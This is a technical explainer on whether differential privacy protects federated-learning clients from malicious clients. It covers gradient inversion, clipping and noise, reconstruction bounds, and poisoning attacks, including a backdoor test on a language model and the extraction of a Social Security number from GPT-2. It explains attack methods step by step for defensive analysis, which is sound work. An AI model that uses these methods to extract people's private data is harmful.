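# Differential privacy against malicious clients in federated learning, and why targeted reconstruction can still succeed

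## Federated learning, its clients and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones can train a model to predict the next word their users will type, or hospitals can train one to read scans, without pooling the messages or scans. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which combines the clients' changes and sends back the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

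Clients in federated learning don't share their data directly, but the model updates they send depend on that data and can reveal parts of it. The standard protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of data can affect what other people receive, which is achieved in practice by adding random noise. Most research on these leaks is about attacks by the server, but a client can also attack other clients. It receives the current model in every round it joins and can influence that model through the updates it sends.

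Whether noise stops a malicious client depends on what the noise is meant to protect. People say differential privacy has failed in two cases, which need different remedies. In the first, an attacker beats the mathematical guarantee. In the second, an attacker obtains something the guarantee never covered, such as a person's entire correspondence when the guarantee covered only individual messages.

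### One round of training

Write w_k for the model at the start of round k. It is a long list of numbers, the model's weights. The server picks some of the clients and sends them w_k. Each of these clients then trains on its own examples. For a batch of examples it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, multiplies it by a small step size η (the learning rate) and subtracts the result from the weights. After one or more such steps client m uploads its new model w_{k,m}, or just the difference from w_k. The server averages the uploads, giving more weight to clients with more data:

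w_{k+1} = Σ_m (n_m / n) · w_{k,m}

Here n_m is the number of examples on client m and n is the total. The server broadcasts w_{k+1}, and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging.

The broadcast is what makes a client dangerous. Suppose that each client takes a single step on all its data, so that w_{k,m} = w_k − η·g_m, where g_m is the gradient on client m's data. Put this into the average and rearrange:

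(w_k − w_{k+1}) / η = Σ_m (n_m / n) · g_m

Any client that took part in both rounds knows the two models and the learning rate on the left side of the equation, so it can compute the average gradient over all clients' data on the right. The client-side attack in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this quotient, the global update. A client also knows its own gradient and can subtract it. If M clients count equally and g is the global update, the average gradient over the others is (M·g − g_own) / (M − 1). With only two clients, this is the other client's gradient.

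In practice, clients usually take several local steps, so the quotient is no longer a gradient at w_k. It mixes gradients that each client computed along its own path, which an attacker has to approximate or simulate. Phones also rarely take part in consecutive rounds. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, suggest that 10,000 phones out of ten million might plausibly be selected for one step. A phone that joins at round k and next at round k + 300 can compute only the total change over those 300 rounds. Ten hospitals that all take part in every round lack this protection, because each can compute the change from every round.

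### Recovering inputs from gradients

The way a gradient reveals data is easiest to see with text. Many language models keep a separate set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and the gradient for those weights is zero unless the word occurs in the input. The non-zero entries therefore show which words someone typed. McMahan and colleagues pointed this out in their original paper, and thought that the sum of many gradients from an image network would be harder to extract data from, though still not safe.

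Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed how much more a gradient can contain. Their attacker knows the model and holds one gradient, ∇W. It makes up a random input x′ and a random label y′, computes the gradient ∇W′ that this dummy pair would produce, and measures the squared distance between the two:

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

Then it adjusts x′ and y′ to make D smaller, and repeats. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and only the data change. When the dummy gradient matches the real one, the dummy input usually looks like the real input. The search needs second derivatives, so the researchers first replaced the network's non-smooth activation functions with smooth ones. With pixel values ranging from 0 to 1, the mean squared error on single images from four datasets was below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. The attack also recovered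 sentences from a conference website almost word for word after about 30 iterations. Attacks of this kind are called gradient inversion.

Those conditions favored the attacker, because the network was untrained and the gradient came from one participant and only a few examples. Even then, larger batches were harder to reconstruct. N examples can be ordered in N! ways that all give the same gradient, so the search had no clear direction to follow. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by updating one dummy example at a time, but larger batches still took more iterations.

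Averaging over clients makes reconstruction much harder for the attacker. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, ten clients each take five steps on batches of 100 images, so one global update combines the gradients of up to 5,000 images. For the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which have 784 pixels each, that is 3.9 million unknown values. The larger of the two networks that McMahan and colleagues trained on MNIST had about 1.7 million weights, so its gradient contains fewer than half as many numbers as there are unknowns, and many different sets of images would fit it.

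In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped search problem with a single lowest point, which is not the case for neural networks, but their experiments showed the same trend. They also found that running several local steps per round makes inversion harder, and that well-trained models are harder to invert than newly initialized ones because different examples produce more similar gradients.

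Averaging protects people as a side effect, and nobody can say in advance by how much. The protection weakens as the number of clients falls. It may also weaken when an attacker wants only one kind of example and does not care about the other 4,900.

### Four attackers, and what encryption does about them

Researchers usually classify attackers by whether they are the server or a client and whether they follow the training protocol, as the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) does. A curious server runs the training correctly but inspects every update it receives. A malicious server also interferes with the training, for example by sending clients a model whose weights it has altered so that their gradients reveal more. A curious client trains honestly but studies the models it receives in the rounds it joins. A malicious client can also alter its data or its updates.

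*The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a later survey, has the same four, but the malicious clients it describes send false updates to spoil the model. For years, the common assumption was that clients might sabotage the model and servers might spy on the data. Yue and colleagues combine these roles in a client that sends harmful updates to help it read other people's data. They argue that this attacker is also more realistic than a spying server, since companies run servers in controlled surroundings while almost anyone may control a client.

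This difference affects how to interpret the evidence for noise as a defence. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, found that differentially private training greatly reduced what an attacker could reconstruct from an intercepted gradient. Their attacker had a single client's gradient, which reveals far more than any other client sees, but could not influence the training. A malicious client sees less clearly but can influence the model and has many rounds to use what it sees, so a defence that works against one of these attackers may not work against the other.

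Secure aggregation is a cryptographic defence against a curious server. In the simplest version of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, suppose two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on the mask 40. The server receives 43 and −35, learns nothing from either number alone, and adds them to get 8. The real protocol uses modular arithmetic and needs much more machinery to handle phones that drop out halfway. The server may still learn from the sum that somebody typed a certain word, but it cannot tell who.

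The masks don't deprive a client of any information, since it never had access to the individual updates. It uses their total, which the masks leave intact because the server needs it to produce w_{k+1}. The server then sends w_{k+1} to the clients, and (w_k − w_{k+1})/η is the same as it would have been without the masks, apart from rounding. Bonawitz and colleagues guarantee that nobody learns more than the sum reveals, but this guarantee doesn't limit how much the sum reveals.

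Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, has the same gap. *BlindFL* (2025), a proposal for federated learning on encrypted updates, acknowledges that its encryption secures the aggregation against the server but does not defend against malicious clients. As long as clients receive a readable model, protecting against them requires changing the average.

### The definition of differential privacy

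Noise changes the average, but adding it does not by itself guarantee protection. When Zhu and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.001 to their gradients, they could still recover images, with some blemishes. At 0.01 the attack failed, but the model's accuracy on a 100-class image task fell from 76.3% to 45.3%. Such a test shows only that the noise stopped one particular attack. Differential privacy is a way to choose the noise so that the protection holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

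Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains an extra unit of data. Call them adjacent. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This means that whatever an attacker observes would have been almost as likely without that unit of data. The privacy budget, ε, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, from about a tenth at ε = 0.1 to a factor of 7.4 at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The parameter δ is a small allowance for the bound to fail altogether. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend keeping δ below one divided by the size of the dataset.

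These factors limit how confident an attacker can become. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain record was in the training data can become at most 88% sure at ε = 2, whatever the output. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no limit. An attack may still fail at a large ε, but the guarantee no longer rules out its success. Current work uses budgets across this range. For example, *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tunes language models across 1,000 simulated clients at ε = 2, 4 and 8.

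The definition is useful against a clever client because its bound holds whatever the client computes from the output, including by gradient inversion, and whatever the client already knows. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an adversary who controls all the training data except the one record being protected.

### Clipping, noise and the cost of many rounds

To hide one contribution, the noise must be large compared with the largest contribution anybody could make. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so training has to impose one. Clipping shrinks any update Δ whose length exceeds a bound C and leaves the others alone:

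Δ̃ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

After that, one client can shift the sum of the updates by at most C. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·C to each coordinate of the sum, and the noise multiplier z determines the privacy budget.

The noise obscures one client's contribution much more than what many clients have in common. Suppose C = 1, z = 1 and 1,000 clients take part. One client's contribution to the average has length at most 0.001, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.001. A direction shared by all 1,000 updates can reach length 1. However, the total noise grows with the number of coordinates. Across a million weights, the noise vector has length about 1, as long as the strongest possible signal. This is one reason people who fine-tune language models under differential privacy prefer to train a small set of added weights and freeze the rest.

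C is also hard to choose, because a large C requires more noise and a small C distorts honest updates. Mehmood and colleagues started all methods from C = 8 on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. With a fixed bound, accuracy was 84.6% at ε = 8 but 55.8% at the stricter privacy budget of ε = 2, only slightly better than guessing. Letting the bound shrink during training raised accuracy to 89.1% and 70.5%, respectively.

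The analysis so far covers one round, but a client sees many. Each new model draws on the same people's data and uses more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting the budgets add up, so 200 rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 20. Better proofs give smaller totals for the same training. Abadi and colleagues considered an example with 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with z = 4 and δ = 0.00001. For the same noise, the best earlier theorem gave a total of ε ≈ 9.34, while their method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26.

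Much of the protection comes from random sampling, because most people's data play no part in most steps. For a million users, with 1,000 of them per round and z = 1, *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) gives a total privacy loss of 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million. With 10,000 users per round, the total after a million rounds is 187. These totals still hold if each round depends on the results of earlier rounds, as it will when a malicious client adapts its next update to the models it has received.

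### One message or the whole phone

The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as one unit of data, and the meaning of ε depends on this choice. Under record-level privacy, adjacent datasets differ in one training example. Abadi and colleagues provide this guarantee by clipping the gradient of each example and adding noise. Under user-level privacy, adjacent datasets differ in all of one client's data.

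For a phone with 500 messages, a record-level guarantee with ε = 2 limits what anyone can learn about whether any single message is present. Removing one message can change the probabilities by up to a factor of e², so removing all 500 can change them by up to e^1000, which is effectively no limit. A bound of ε = 2 for the whole phone would need ε = 0.004 for each message. A repeated secret falls in between, so a password that appears in 50 of the messages has a bound of ε = 100. *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) makes the same point for language models, wearables and personalised services, where one client supplies many related records.

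McMahan and colleagues judged this conversion impractical and protected the user directly. Their method, DP-FedAvg, clips the whole update from each phone, so the limit on how far a user can move the model is the same whether they typed five messages or 500. On data from 763,430 users, they matched the 17.5% next-word accuracy of ordinary training with a user-level ε of 4.6. This took roughly 60 times as much computation, because they needed about 5,000 users per round instead of the 100 used in ordinary training.

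Client-level differential privacy is impractical for a group of ten hospitals. Each hospital contributes a tenth of the average, so noise large enough to hide one hospital's contribution also hides what the model should learn. Hospitals tend to protect individual records instead. Even then, a record may be the wrong unit, since a patient with twelve scans has twelve records.

### Where the noise goes in

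Someone has to add the noise, and there are three standard arrangements.

| Placement | Who adds the noise | Whom a client must trust | Who sees its unnoised update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, once, to the combined update | The server | The server |
| Distributed | Every client, one share each | The secure aggregation, and other clients to add their shares | Nobody else |
| Local | Every client, in full | Nobody else | Nobody else |

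Differential privacy generally requires more noise when clients trust the server less. With m clients, the central server adds noise of size z·C to the sum. In the distributed arrangement, each client adds noise of size z·C/√m, which is too little to protect it alone. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the total, where the combined noise again has size z·C. This holds only if every client adds its share, and a hostile client may not. Under local privacy, every client adds the full z·C, so the noise in the sum is √m times as large, or about 32 times for 1,000 clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that successful local deployments have relied on enormous numbers of reports. Snap, for instance, trained a spam classifier with up to a billion.

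In all three arrangements, a client that receives the new model gets a noised average. Where the noise is added does not determine whether the guarantee protects a single record or a client's entire dataset, and the word "local" can mislead because it is used for both. In the survey's definition, local privacy hides a client's entire dataset, meaning that the upload would have been almost as likely from any other data. Yue and colleagues use "local differential privacy" for a method in which clients clip each example's gradient and set the noise accordingly, which protects single records. A hospital using that method hides whether a particular scan was in its training set, but it has no comparable guarantee for what its scans have in common.

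## What the guarantee promises when some participants are hostile

Differential privacy does not require participants to be honest. Its definition covers every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker has written everything except the victim's data. So if the server clips the updates, adds the right amount of noise to their sum and releases only that noisy sum, a malicious client cannot raise the victim's privacy loss above the stated ε, whatever it sends. People often miss this because poisoning attacks do make models trained without differential privacy leak more.

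Later work also allows for the attacker in Abadi and colleagues' work, who controls every record except the victim's. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) describe this attacker in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) note in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that bounds for an attacker who knows all the other records also cover one who poisons them.

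One round of training shows why. Call the victim's clipped update v, with length at most C. The other honest clients' updates add up to u, and the malicious clients' updates add up to h. The server releases

u + h + v + noise

and without the victim it would release u + h + noise. Suppose the attacker even knows u. It can subtract u and h, which leaves v + noise in one case and noise alone in the other. Its own contribution h has dropped out. It still has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most C apart and whose spread is z·C, and it controls neither C nor z. A huge h may ruin the model, but it doesn't make v easier to see.

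The attacker can use h to change the next model, and therefore the update the victim computes from it. The attacker might, for instance, make that update as long as clipping allows, but the calculation of ε already assumes an update of that length.

The guarantee holds only if the noise and the privacy accounting are correct, and sometimes they aren't. The usual training method is DP-SGD, the record-level procedure from Abadi and colleagues. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes audits in which four DP-SGD algorithms, including the implementation in Meta's Opacus library, leaked more than their stated ε allowed. The standard analysis had wrongly treated DP-SGD as a simpler mechanism with a stronger guarantee, so the excess leakage did not require a hostile participant.

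### An attacker that adapts from round to round

A malicious client can study each new model before it designs its next update, and it may do so for hundreds of rounds. The guarantee still adds up in the same way. Suppose round k on its own satisfies differential privacy with budget ε_k. Let o_1, …, o_T be the models that the server releases, and compare the probability of the whole sequence with the victim's data (D) and without it (D′). By the chain rule of probability,

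Pr[o_1, …, o_T | D] / Pr[o_1, …, o_T | D′] = Π_k ( Pr[o_k | o_1, …, o_{k−1}, D] / Pr[o_k | o_1, …, o_{k−1}, D′] )

The numerator and denominator of the factor for round k hold the same earlier models fixed, so the attacker's update is the same in both, whatever rule the attacker used to compute it from those models. If the rule also used random choices, we hold those fixed too. The guarantee for one round covers every choice of the other participants' data, including this one, so the factor is at most e^(ε_k). Multiplying the factors gives at most e^(ε_1 + … + ε_T), the same bound as for an attacker that never adapts.

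This property is called adaptive composition. Even honest training relies on it, because each gradient depends on earlier models. However, the server has to fix the noise, the clipping bound and the number of rounds beforehand. If an attacker could get the server to lower the noise or train for longer, the total privacy loss would have to include the extra loss.

The guarantee also covers a client that watches every round. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the standard analysis of DP-SGD accounts for the release of every noised gradient, and the guarantee for the final model follows from that. They also tested an attacker who knew all the training images except one and searched for an image whose gradients matched the noised gradients from all steps. At large ε, this attack's reconstructions had errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of an attack that saw only the final model. But it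 began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### How much an intact guarantee lets an attacker guess

An attack can succeed without breaking the guarantee, because a finite ε permits some leakage. The simplest case is a short secret, such as a PIN, with m equally likely values. Let D_s be the dataset in which the victim's secret is s, and D_0 the dataset without the victim's record. The attacker knows everything else, sees the output and names one value, G. Its chance of being right is

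(1/m) · Σ_s Pr[G = s | D_s]

Since D_s and D_0 differ by one record, each probability in the sum is at most e^ε times what it would be under D_0, if we ignore δ. Therefore

success ≤ (e^ε / m) · Σ_s Pr[G = s | D_0] ≤ e^ε / m

The last step holds because the attacker names only one value, so its probabilities of naming each possible value add up to at most 1.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a blind guess is right 0.01% of the time. At ε = 2, e^ε is 7.4, which limits an attacker's chance of guessing the PIN to about 0.07%. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the limit is about 30%. For a six-digit code at ε = 8, it is about 0.3%. An attacker with three tries can do at most three times as well.

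These figures are upper bounds, so an attacker won't necessarily recover three PINs in ten at ε = 8. The actual rate depends on the model, the data and the attack, and may be close to that of blind guessing.

Some values of a real secret are usually more likely than others. In that case, 1/m in the bound becomes the probability of the most likely value, and the ceiling rises. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for several kinds of secret, the largest ε that keeps the attacker's advantage below 5%. Advantage is the increase in the attacker's success rate divided by the largest possible increase. The largest ε was 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for names in emails, which the surrounding text often makes easy to guess, and 0.25 for nine-digit numerical passwords, because so many people choose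 the same few, such as 123456789.

The same privacy budget can thus protect some people much less than others. At ε = 1, the bound on the advantage was far below 5% for a typical password but 24% for the most popular one. Tests that plant only random numbers in the training data don't reveal this difference.

Swanberg and colleagues measure ε differently, by swapping one record for another instead of removing it. If p is the probability that a blind guess succeeds, their ceiling is

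e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Unlike e^ε · p, this bound never exceeds 1. For a PIN at ε = 10 it is 69%, whereas e^ε/m is above 100% and so sets no limit. But the privacy budget for swapping a record is not interchangeable with the budget for adding or removing one. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so an add-or-remove guarantee of ε implies only a 2ε guarantee for swaps.

### Copies of the same secret

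As with the password in 50 messages, a secret that appears in k records has an effective budget of kε, because removing each record can change the probabilities by another factor of e^ε. This is called group privacy. For a secret with m equally likely values, the ceiling becomes e^(kε)/m. At ε = 2 per record, a few copies are enough to remove the protection:

| Records containing the secret | Effective ε | Ceiling for a four-digit PIN | Ceiling for a six-digit code |
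|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 8 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 10 | No limit | 2% |
| 7 | 14 | No limit | No limit |

Under user-level privacy, all the copies on one phone count as one, but copies on different phones still count separately. If five colleagues have the same door code in their messages, k = 5 for that code. Quoting or forwarding an email creates more of these copies.

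An attacker cannot raise k by adding its own copies, because k counts only the copies that would disappear along with the victim's secret. The attacker's data are the same whether or not the victim takes part, so they are in both of the datasets we compare.

Group privacy also assumes that we can tell which records reveal the secret. A relative's record may reveal a patient's diagnosis, for example. Swanberg and colleagues therefore require that the targets' unknown data be independent, and warn that the standard guarantee for one record fails when records are correlated. An attacker may then learn about the victim from data that would be present even without the victim's record.

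### Bounds on reconstructing whole records

Gradient inversion aims to recover whole images or sentences, which are much larger targets than a PIN. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) extends the PIN argument to these. It assumes an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the finished model and every training record but one. The attacker's knowledge of the missing record is described by a probability distribution, the prior. An attack succeeds if its reconstruction is within a chosen distance of the true record. Let κ be the probability that the best guess based on the prior alone comes that close. Under ε-differential privacy, no attack can succeed with probability above κ · e^ε. If the secret is equally likely to be any of m values and the attacker must match it exactly, κ is 1/m and the bound is the same as for the PIN.

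This explains how a large ε can prevent reconstruction while still leaking membership, meaning whether a record was in the training data. An attacker guessing membership at random is right half the time, and at ε = 8 may be almost certain. For an image with 784 pixels, suppose the attacker knows only an upper limit on its length as a vector. If a reconstruction counts as a success when it lies within half that limit of the true image, κ is at most (1/2)^784. The bound then rules out any realistic chance of success until ε reaches several hundred.

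The argument depends on the attacker knowing little about the data. Real images are far from uniform, and an attacker who already has ten candidate photographs of a patient starts with a one in ten chance of picking the right one (κ = 0.1). The argument also depends on what counts as success. Balle and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both give the example of a photograph of a car, where the harm may come from revealing the number plate alone. If four digits of the plate are unknown, the attacker has only 10,000 combinations to choose from, and the thousands of other pixels don't make the guess harder.

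For Gaussian noise, the ceiling κ · e^ε is usually much too high. A single ε describes this noise poorly, and a better measure is ρ, which for one release with noise multiplier z is 1/(2z²). Balle and colleagues proved that an attack then succeeds with probability at most

exp( −(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)² )

as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ). Gaussian noise with ρ of about 1.05 satisfies differential privacy at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Putting this into the formula lowers the ceiling for a four-digit PIN from 30% to 1.8%. Copies remain dangerous, however. Two copies of a record can shift the sum twice as far, which multiplies ρ by four and raises the ceiling to 38%. With three copies the bound disappears.

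Kulynych and colleagues used the whole curve of errors that an attacker must make when trying to detect a record to derive one bound for re-identifying a person, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. They applied it to the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6. In the worst case, a standard analysis allowed an attacker's success rate to rise by more than 99 percentage points, while theirs allowed 52. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the possible rise was less than 0.001 percentage points. The simple bound κ · e^ε gives no limit in that case, so a large ε does not by itself show that a system is unsafe.

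Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, approached the problem from the size of the error. For a number between 0 and M, they showed that the attacker's mean squared error is at least

M² / (4 · (e^ε − 1))

For a value between 0 and 100, such as an age, ε = 2 gives an error of almost 20 in either direction. An attacker might be 88% sure that a person's record was in the data and still have only a vague idea of that person's age. At ε = 8, the same formula gives an error of less than one year.

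This result also assumes an attacker who knows all the other records, but the formula above applies only to unbiased attackers, whose guesses are right on average whatever the true value. An attacker with prior knowledge can do better than the formula allows without using the model. For example, someone who knows that most patients in a ward are about 80 years old can guess 80 every time. The full theorem adds a term for this bias.

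### Why the same ε can give different results

For a bound to be useful, it should be close to what a good attack can achieve. Hayes and colleagues tested this with an attacker who has a short list of candidates for the missing record. The attack works as follows:

1. For every training step, subtract the gradients of all known records from the noised total.
2. Compute the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at that step.
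3. Multiply this gradient, coordinate by coordinate, with what is left of the total, and add up the products over all coordinates and steps.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest score.

The noise contributes about equally to each candidate's score, while the true record's gradient adds to that record's score at every step. With ten candidates on CIFAR-10, this attack came very close to the upper bound calculated directly from the noise in DP-SGD. With many more candidates and a large ε, it fell further short of the bound.

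They then held the guarantee fixed at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 and varied the share of the data used in each of 100 steps, adjusting the noise to match. When each step used 1% of the data, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, the figures rose to 35% and 32%. A blind guess among ten candidates is right 10% of the time. Two systems can therefore have the same ε and δ and differ considerably in how well they resist reconstruction.

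The most recent work, *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026), shows that whether reconstruction is possible depends on how ρ compares with the dimension d of the data, roughly the number of values the attacker has to recover. If ρ is much smaller than d, no attack can accurately reconstruct a record whose values vary independently. A simple attack succeeds when ρ is much larger than d, at least on linear regression with noise added to the trained weights.

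The attack relies on the fact that, at the best weights for a linear model, the gradients of all the examples and of the penalty on large weights add up to zero. An attacker who knows every example but one can add up the known gradients and work out the missing one, which points along the unknown example. Noise in the weights makes this direction less accurate, with a relative squared error of about d/ρ.

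The threshold depends on the effective dimension of the data. If all the images lie close to an s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, the threshold falls from d to s. Experiments confirmed this on CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, which have 3,072 values each. Most current work uses ρ near 1, which is far from the threshold for such images. But the effective dimension may be much smaller in a targeted attack, because an attacker who has chosen one kind of record may already know most of what those records have in common.

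Exact or near-exact recovery isn't always the right test either, because a partial reconstruction can do harm. A blurred face, for example, may be enough to identify someone. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) therefore bounds the expected distortion of a reconstructed image instead of the probability of a close match.

A malicious client rarely knows every record but one. The upper bounds still apply to it, since an attacker with less knowledge cannot do better. The successful attacks are harder for such a client to carry out, because they depend on adding up or subtracting everyone else's gradients exactly.

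### How poisoning brings out the worst case

The guarantee has to cover the worst combination of dataset and record, but most records leak much less than that worst case. In a large set of animal photographs, one more ordinary picture of a horse hardly changes the model, because many similar pictures already push it in the same direction. A mislabelled or very unusual picture changes the model more, so its presence in the training data is easier to detect. An attacker cannot alter the victim's record, but it can alter the data around that record until an ordinary example has as much influence as an unusual one. This moves the victim's actual leakage towards the limit set by ε, which stays the same.

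*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on centrally trained models without differential privacy. The attacker was weaker in some ways than a malicious client, because it could add data to the training set only once, before training, and could then only query the finished model.

A nearest-neighbour classifier illustrates the idea. It labels an image by a majority vote among, say, the five most similar training images. An attacker wants to know whether a certain picture of a ship is in the training data. The attacker adds four exact copies of the picture, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "dog", and a slightly altered copy labelled "dog". If the original is in the data, the five nearest images are the original and its four exact copies, and "ship" wins by three to two. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the fifth place and "dog" wins. The attacker can therefore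 find out whether the picture is there by querying the classifier with it once.

Adding correctly labelled copies would not help. The model would then recognise the ship with or without the victim's picture, so that picture would make less difference than before.

A similar attack works on neural networks, even though they don't count votes. The researchers chose 250 images at random from CIFAR-10. For each image, they added copies to the training data that all had the same wrong label. A network trained on these copies learns to assign the wrong label, so the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier. For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the right label had been above 99.9% whether or not the picture was in the training data. After 16 poisoned copies were added, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the picture and between 0% and 2.4% without it. Any confidence above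 2.4% therefore showed that the picture was in the training data.

With eight poisoned copies per target, the attack detected 59% of the images that were in the training data, up from 7% without poisoning. In both cases it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images that were not. Poisoning had the largest effect on the images that had been hardest to detect. For the hardest 5%, four poisoned copies raised the detection rate from 0.1%, no better than chance, to 43%. Poisoning made little difference for the easiest 5%, whose detection rate was already 73%.

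If we ignore δ, the guarantee limits the detection rate to at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. Detecting 7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires an ε of at least 4.2, and detecting 59% requires at least 6.4. For the safest images, the smallest ε consistent with the attack rose from 0 to 6.1. If the model had been trained with ε = 2, no attacker could have detected more than 0.74% of the images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with or without poison.

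Tramèr and colleagues obtained a similar result for text. They planted a canary, an artificial six-digit secret, in a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured how many guesses an attacker with access to the trained language model needed to find it. Adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median from 9,018 guesses to 230. If the secret occurs in only one record, finding it within 230 guesses half the time requires an ε of at least 7.7, compared with 4.0 for the attack without poison.

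These image models were trained without differential privacy, but some tests approximated its clipping step by capping how much any example could add to the training error. With a moderate cap, one mislabelled copy still helped the attacker a little, and further copies made the attack worse. A much tighter cap reduced detection without poisoning almost to chance, though poisoning could still triple the attack's success rate. The tighter cap also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. Capping without noise gives no formal guarantee.

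### Later tests against differentially private training

Group privacy also limits how much an attacker's own records can affect a model. If k poisoned records go into training, they can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(kε), apart from δ. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences and attacks interact, includes an experiment on backdoors, in which poisoned examples train a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. On a language model with three billion parameters, DP-SGD at ε = 1 suppressed the backdoor as long as there were few poisoned examples, but reduced accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points from a baseline of 95.76%. Other studies disagree on how much DP-SGD helps against poisoning. *Amulet* discusses one that found private models more susceptible than unprotected ones, and another that attributed the benefit to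 clipping alone, at privacy budgets too large for a meaningful guarantee.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. Its attacker wants a secret, such as a US Social Security number, and knows the form in which it appears but not the number itself. The attacker trains the model to give a high error on many similar numbers. The victim's data then lower the error only at the true number, which makes it stand out sharply from its neighbours.

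DP-SGD stopped the poisoned model from producing the secret when prompted. The researchers then measured the model's error on each number in a list of candidates and how much that error rose when they changed a few digits. They ranked the candidates by the size of this rise relative to the original error. The ranking sometimes identified the secret in the poisoned model, and the researchers concluded that differential privacy as currently used does not protect against such attacks.

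The researchers' results support a narrower conclusion. They tested one Social Security number on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The true number ranked first only at the two lowest noise levels, where they list ε as infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 500, it ranked between 6th and 50th among the candidates. At ε = 10, it ranked between 51st and 100th, and its score was below the decoys' average.

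A place in the first 100 means little if the list of candidates is short. If the list had contained all one billion nine-digit numbers, and the secret had occurred in one record, ε = 10 would have limited the secret's chance of reaching the first 100 to about 0.2%. A secret with a below-average score would have been unlikely to rank that high among a billion candidates, so the list was probably much shorter.

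Differential privacy's guarantee covers anything computed from the model's weights, including the shape of the error around a record, although Al Mamun and colleagues also argue that it limits only the record's influence on the weights and not that shape. The real difficulty in their experiment was that the noise increased the poisoned model's error on new text, from 0.71 with no guarantee and almost no noise to 4.81 at ε = 10.

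## Who adds the noise, and how much of it a hostile client can remove

The limits on what an attacker can guess hold only if the planned amount of noise ends up in the global update. A hostile client can leave out noise it was supposed to add and subtract noise whose exact values it knows, but it cannot remove the rest. How much it can remove therefore depends on whether the server adds the noise, each client adds a share of it, or each client adds the full amount.

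### Noise from the server

Under central differential privacy, hostile clients cannot remove any noise, because the server draws it and keeps its values secret. Even if all the other clients collude and subtract their own updates, the full noise still masks the victim's update. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) defines user-level privacy against such collusion. The definition assumes an honest server, lets a group of clients collude and adapt their messages to everything they have seen, and compares only datasets that differ in an honest client's data.

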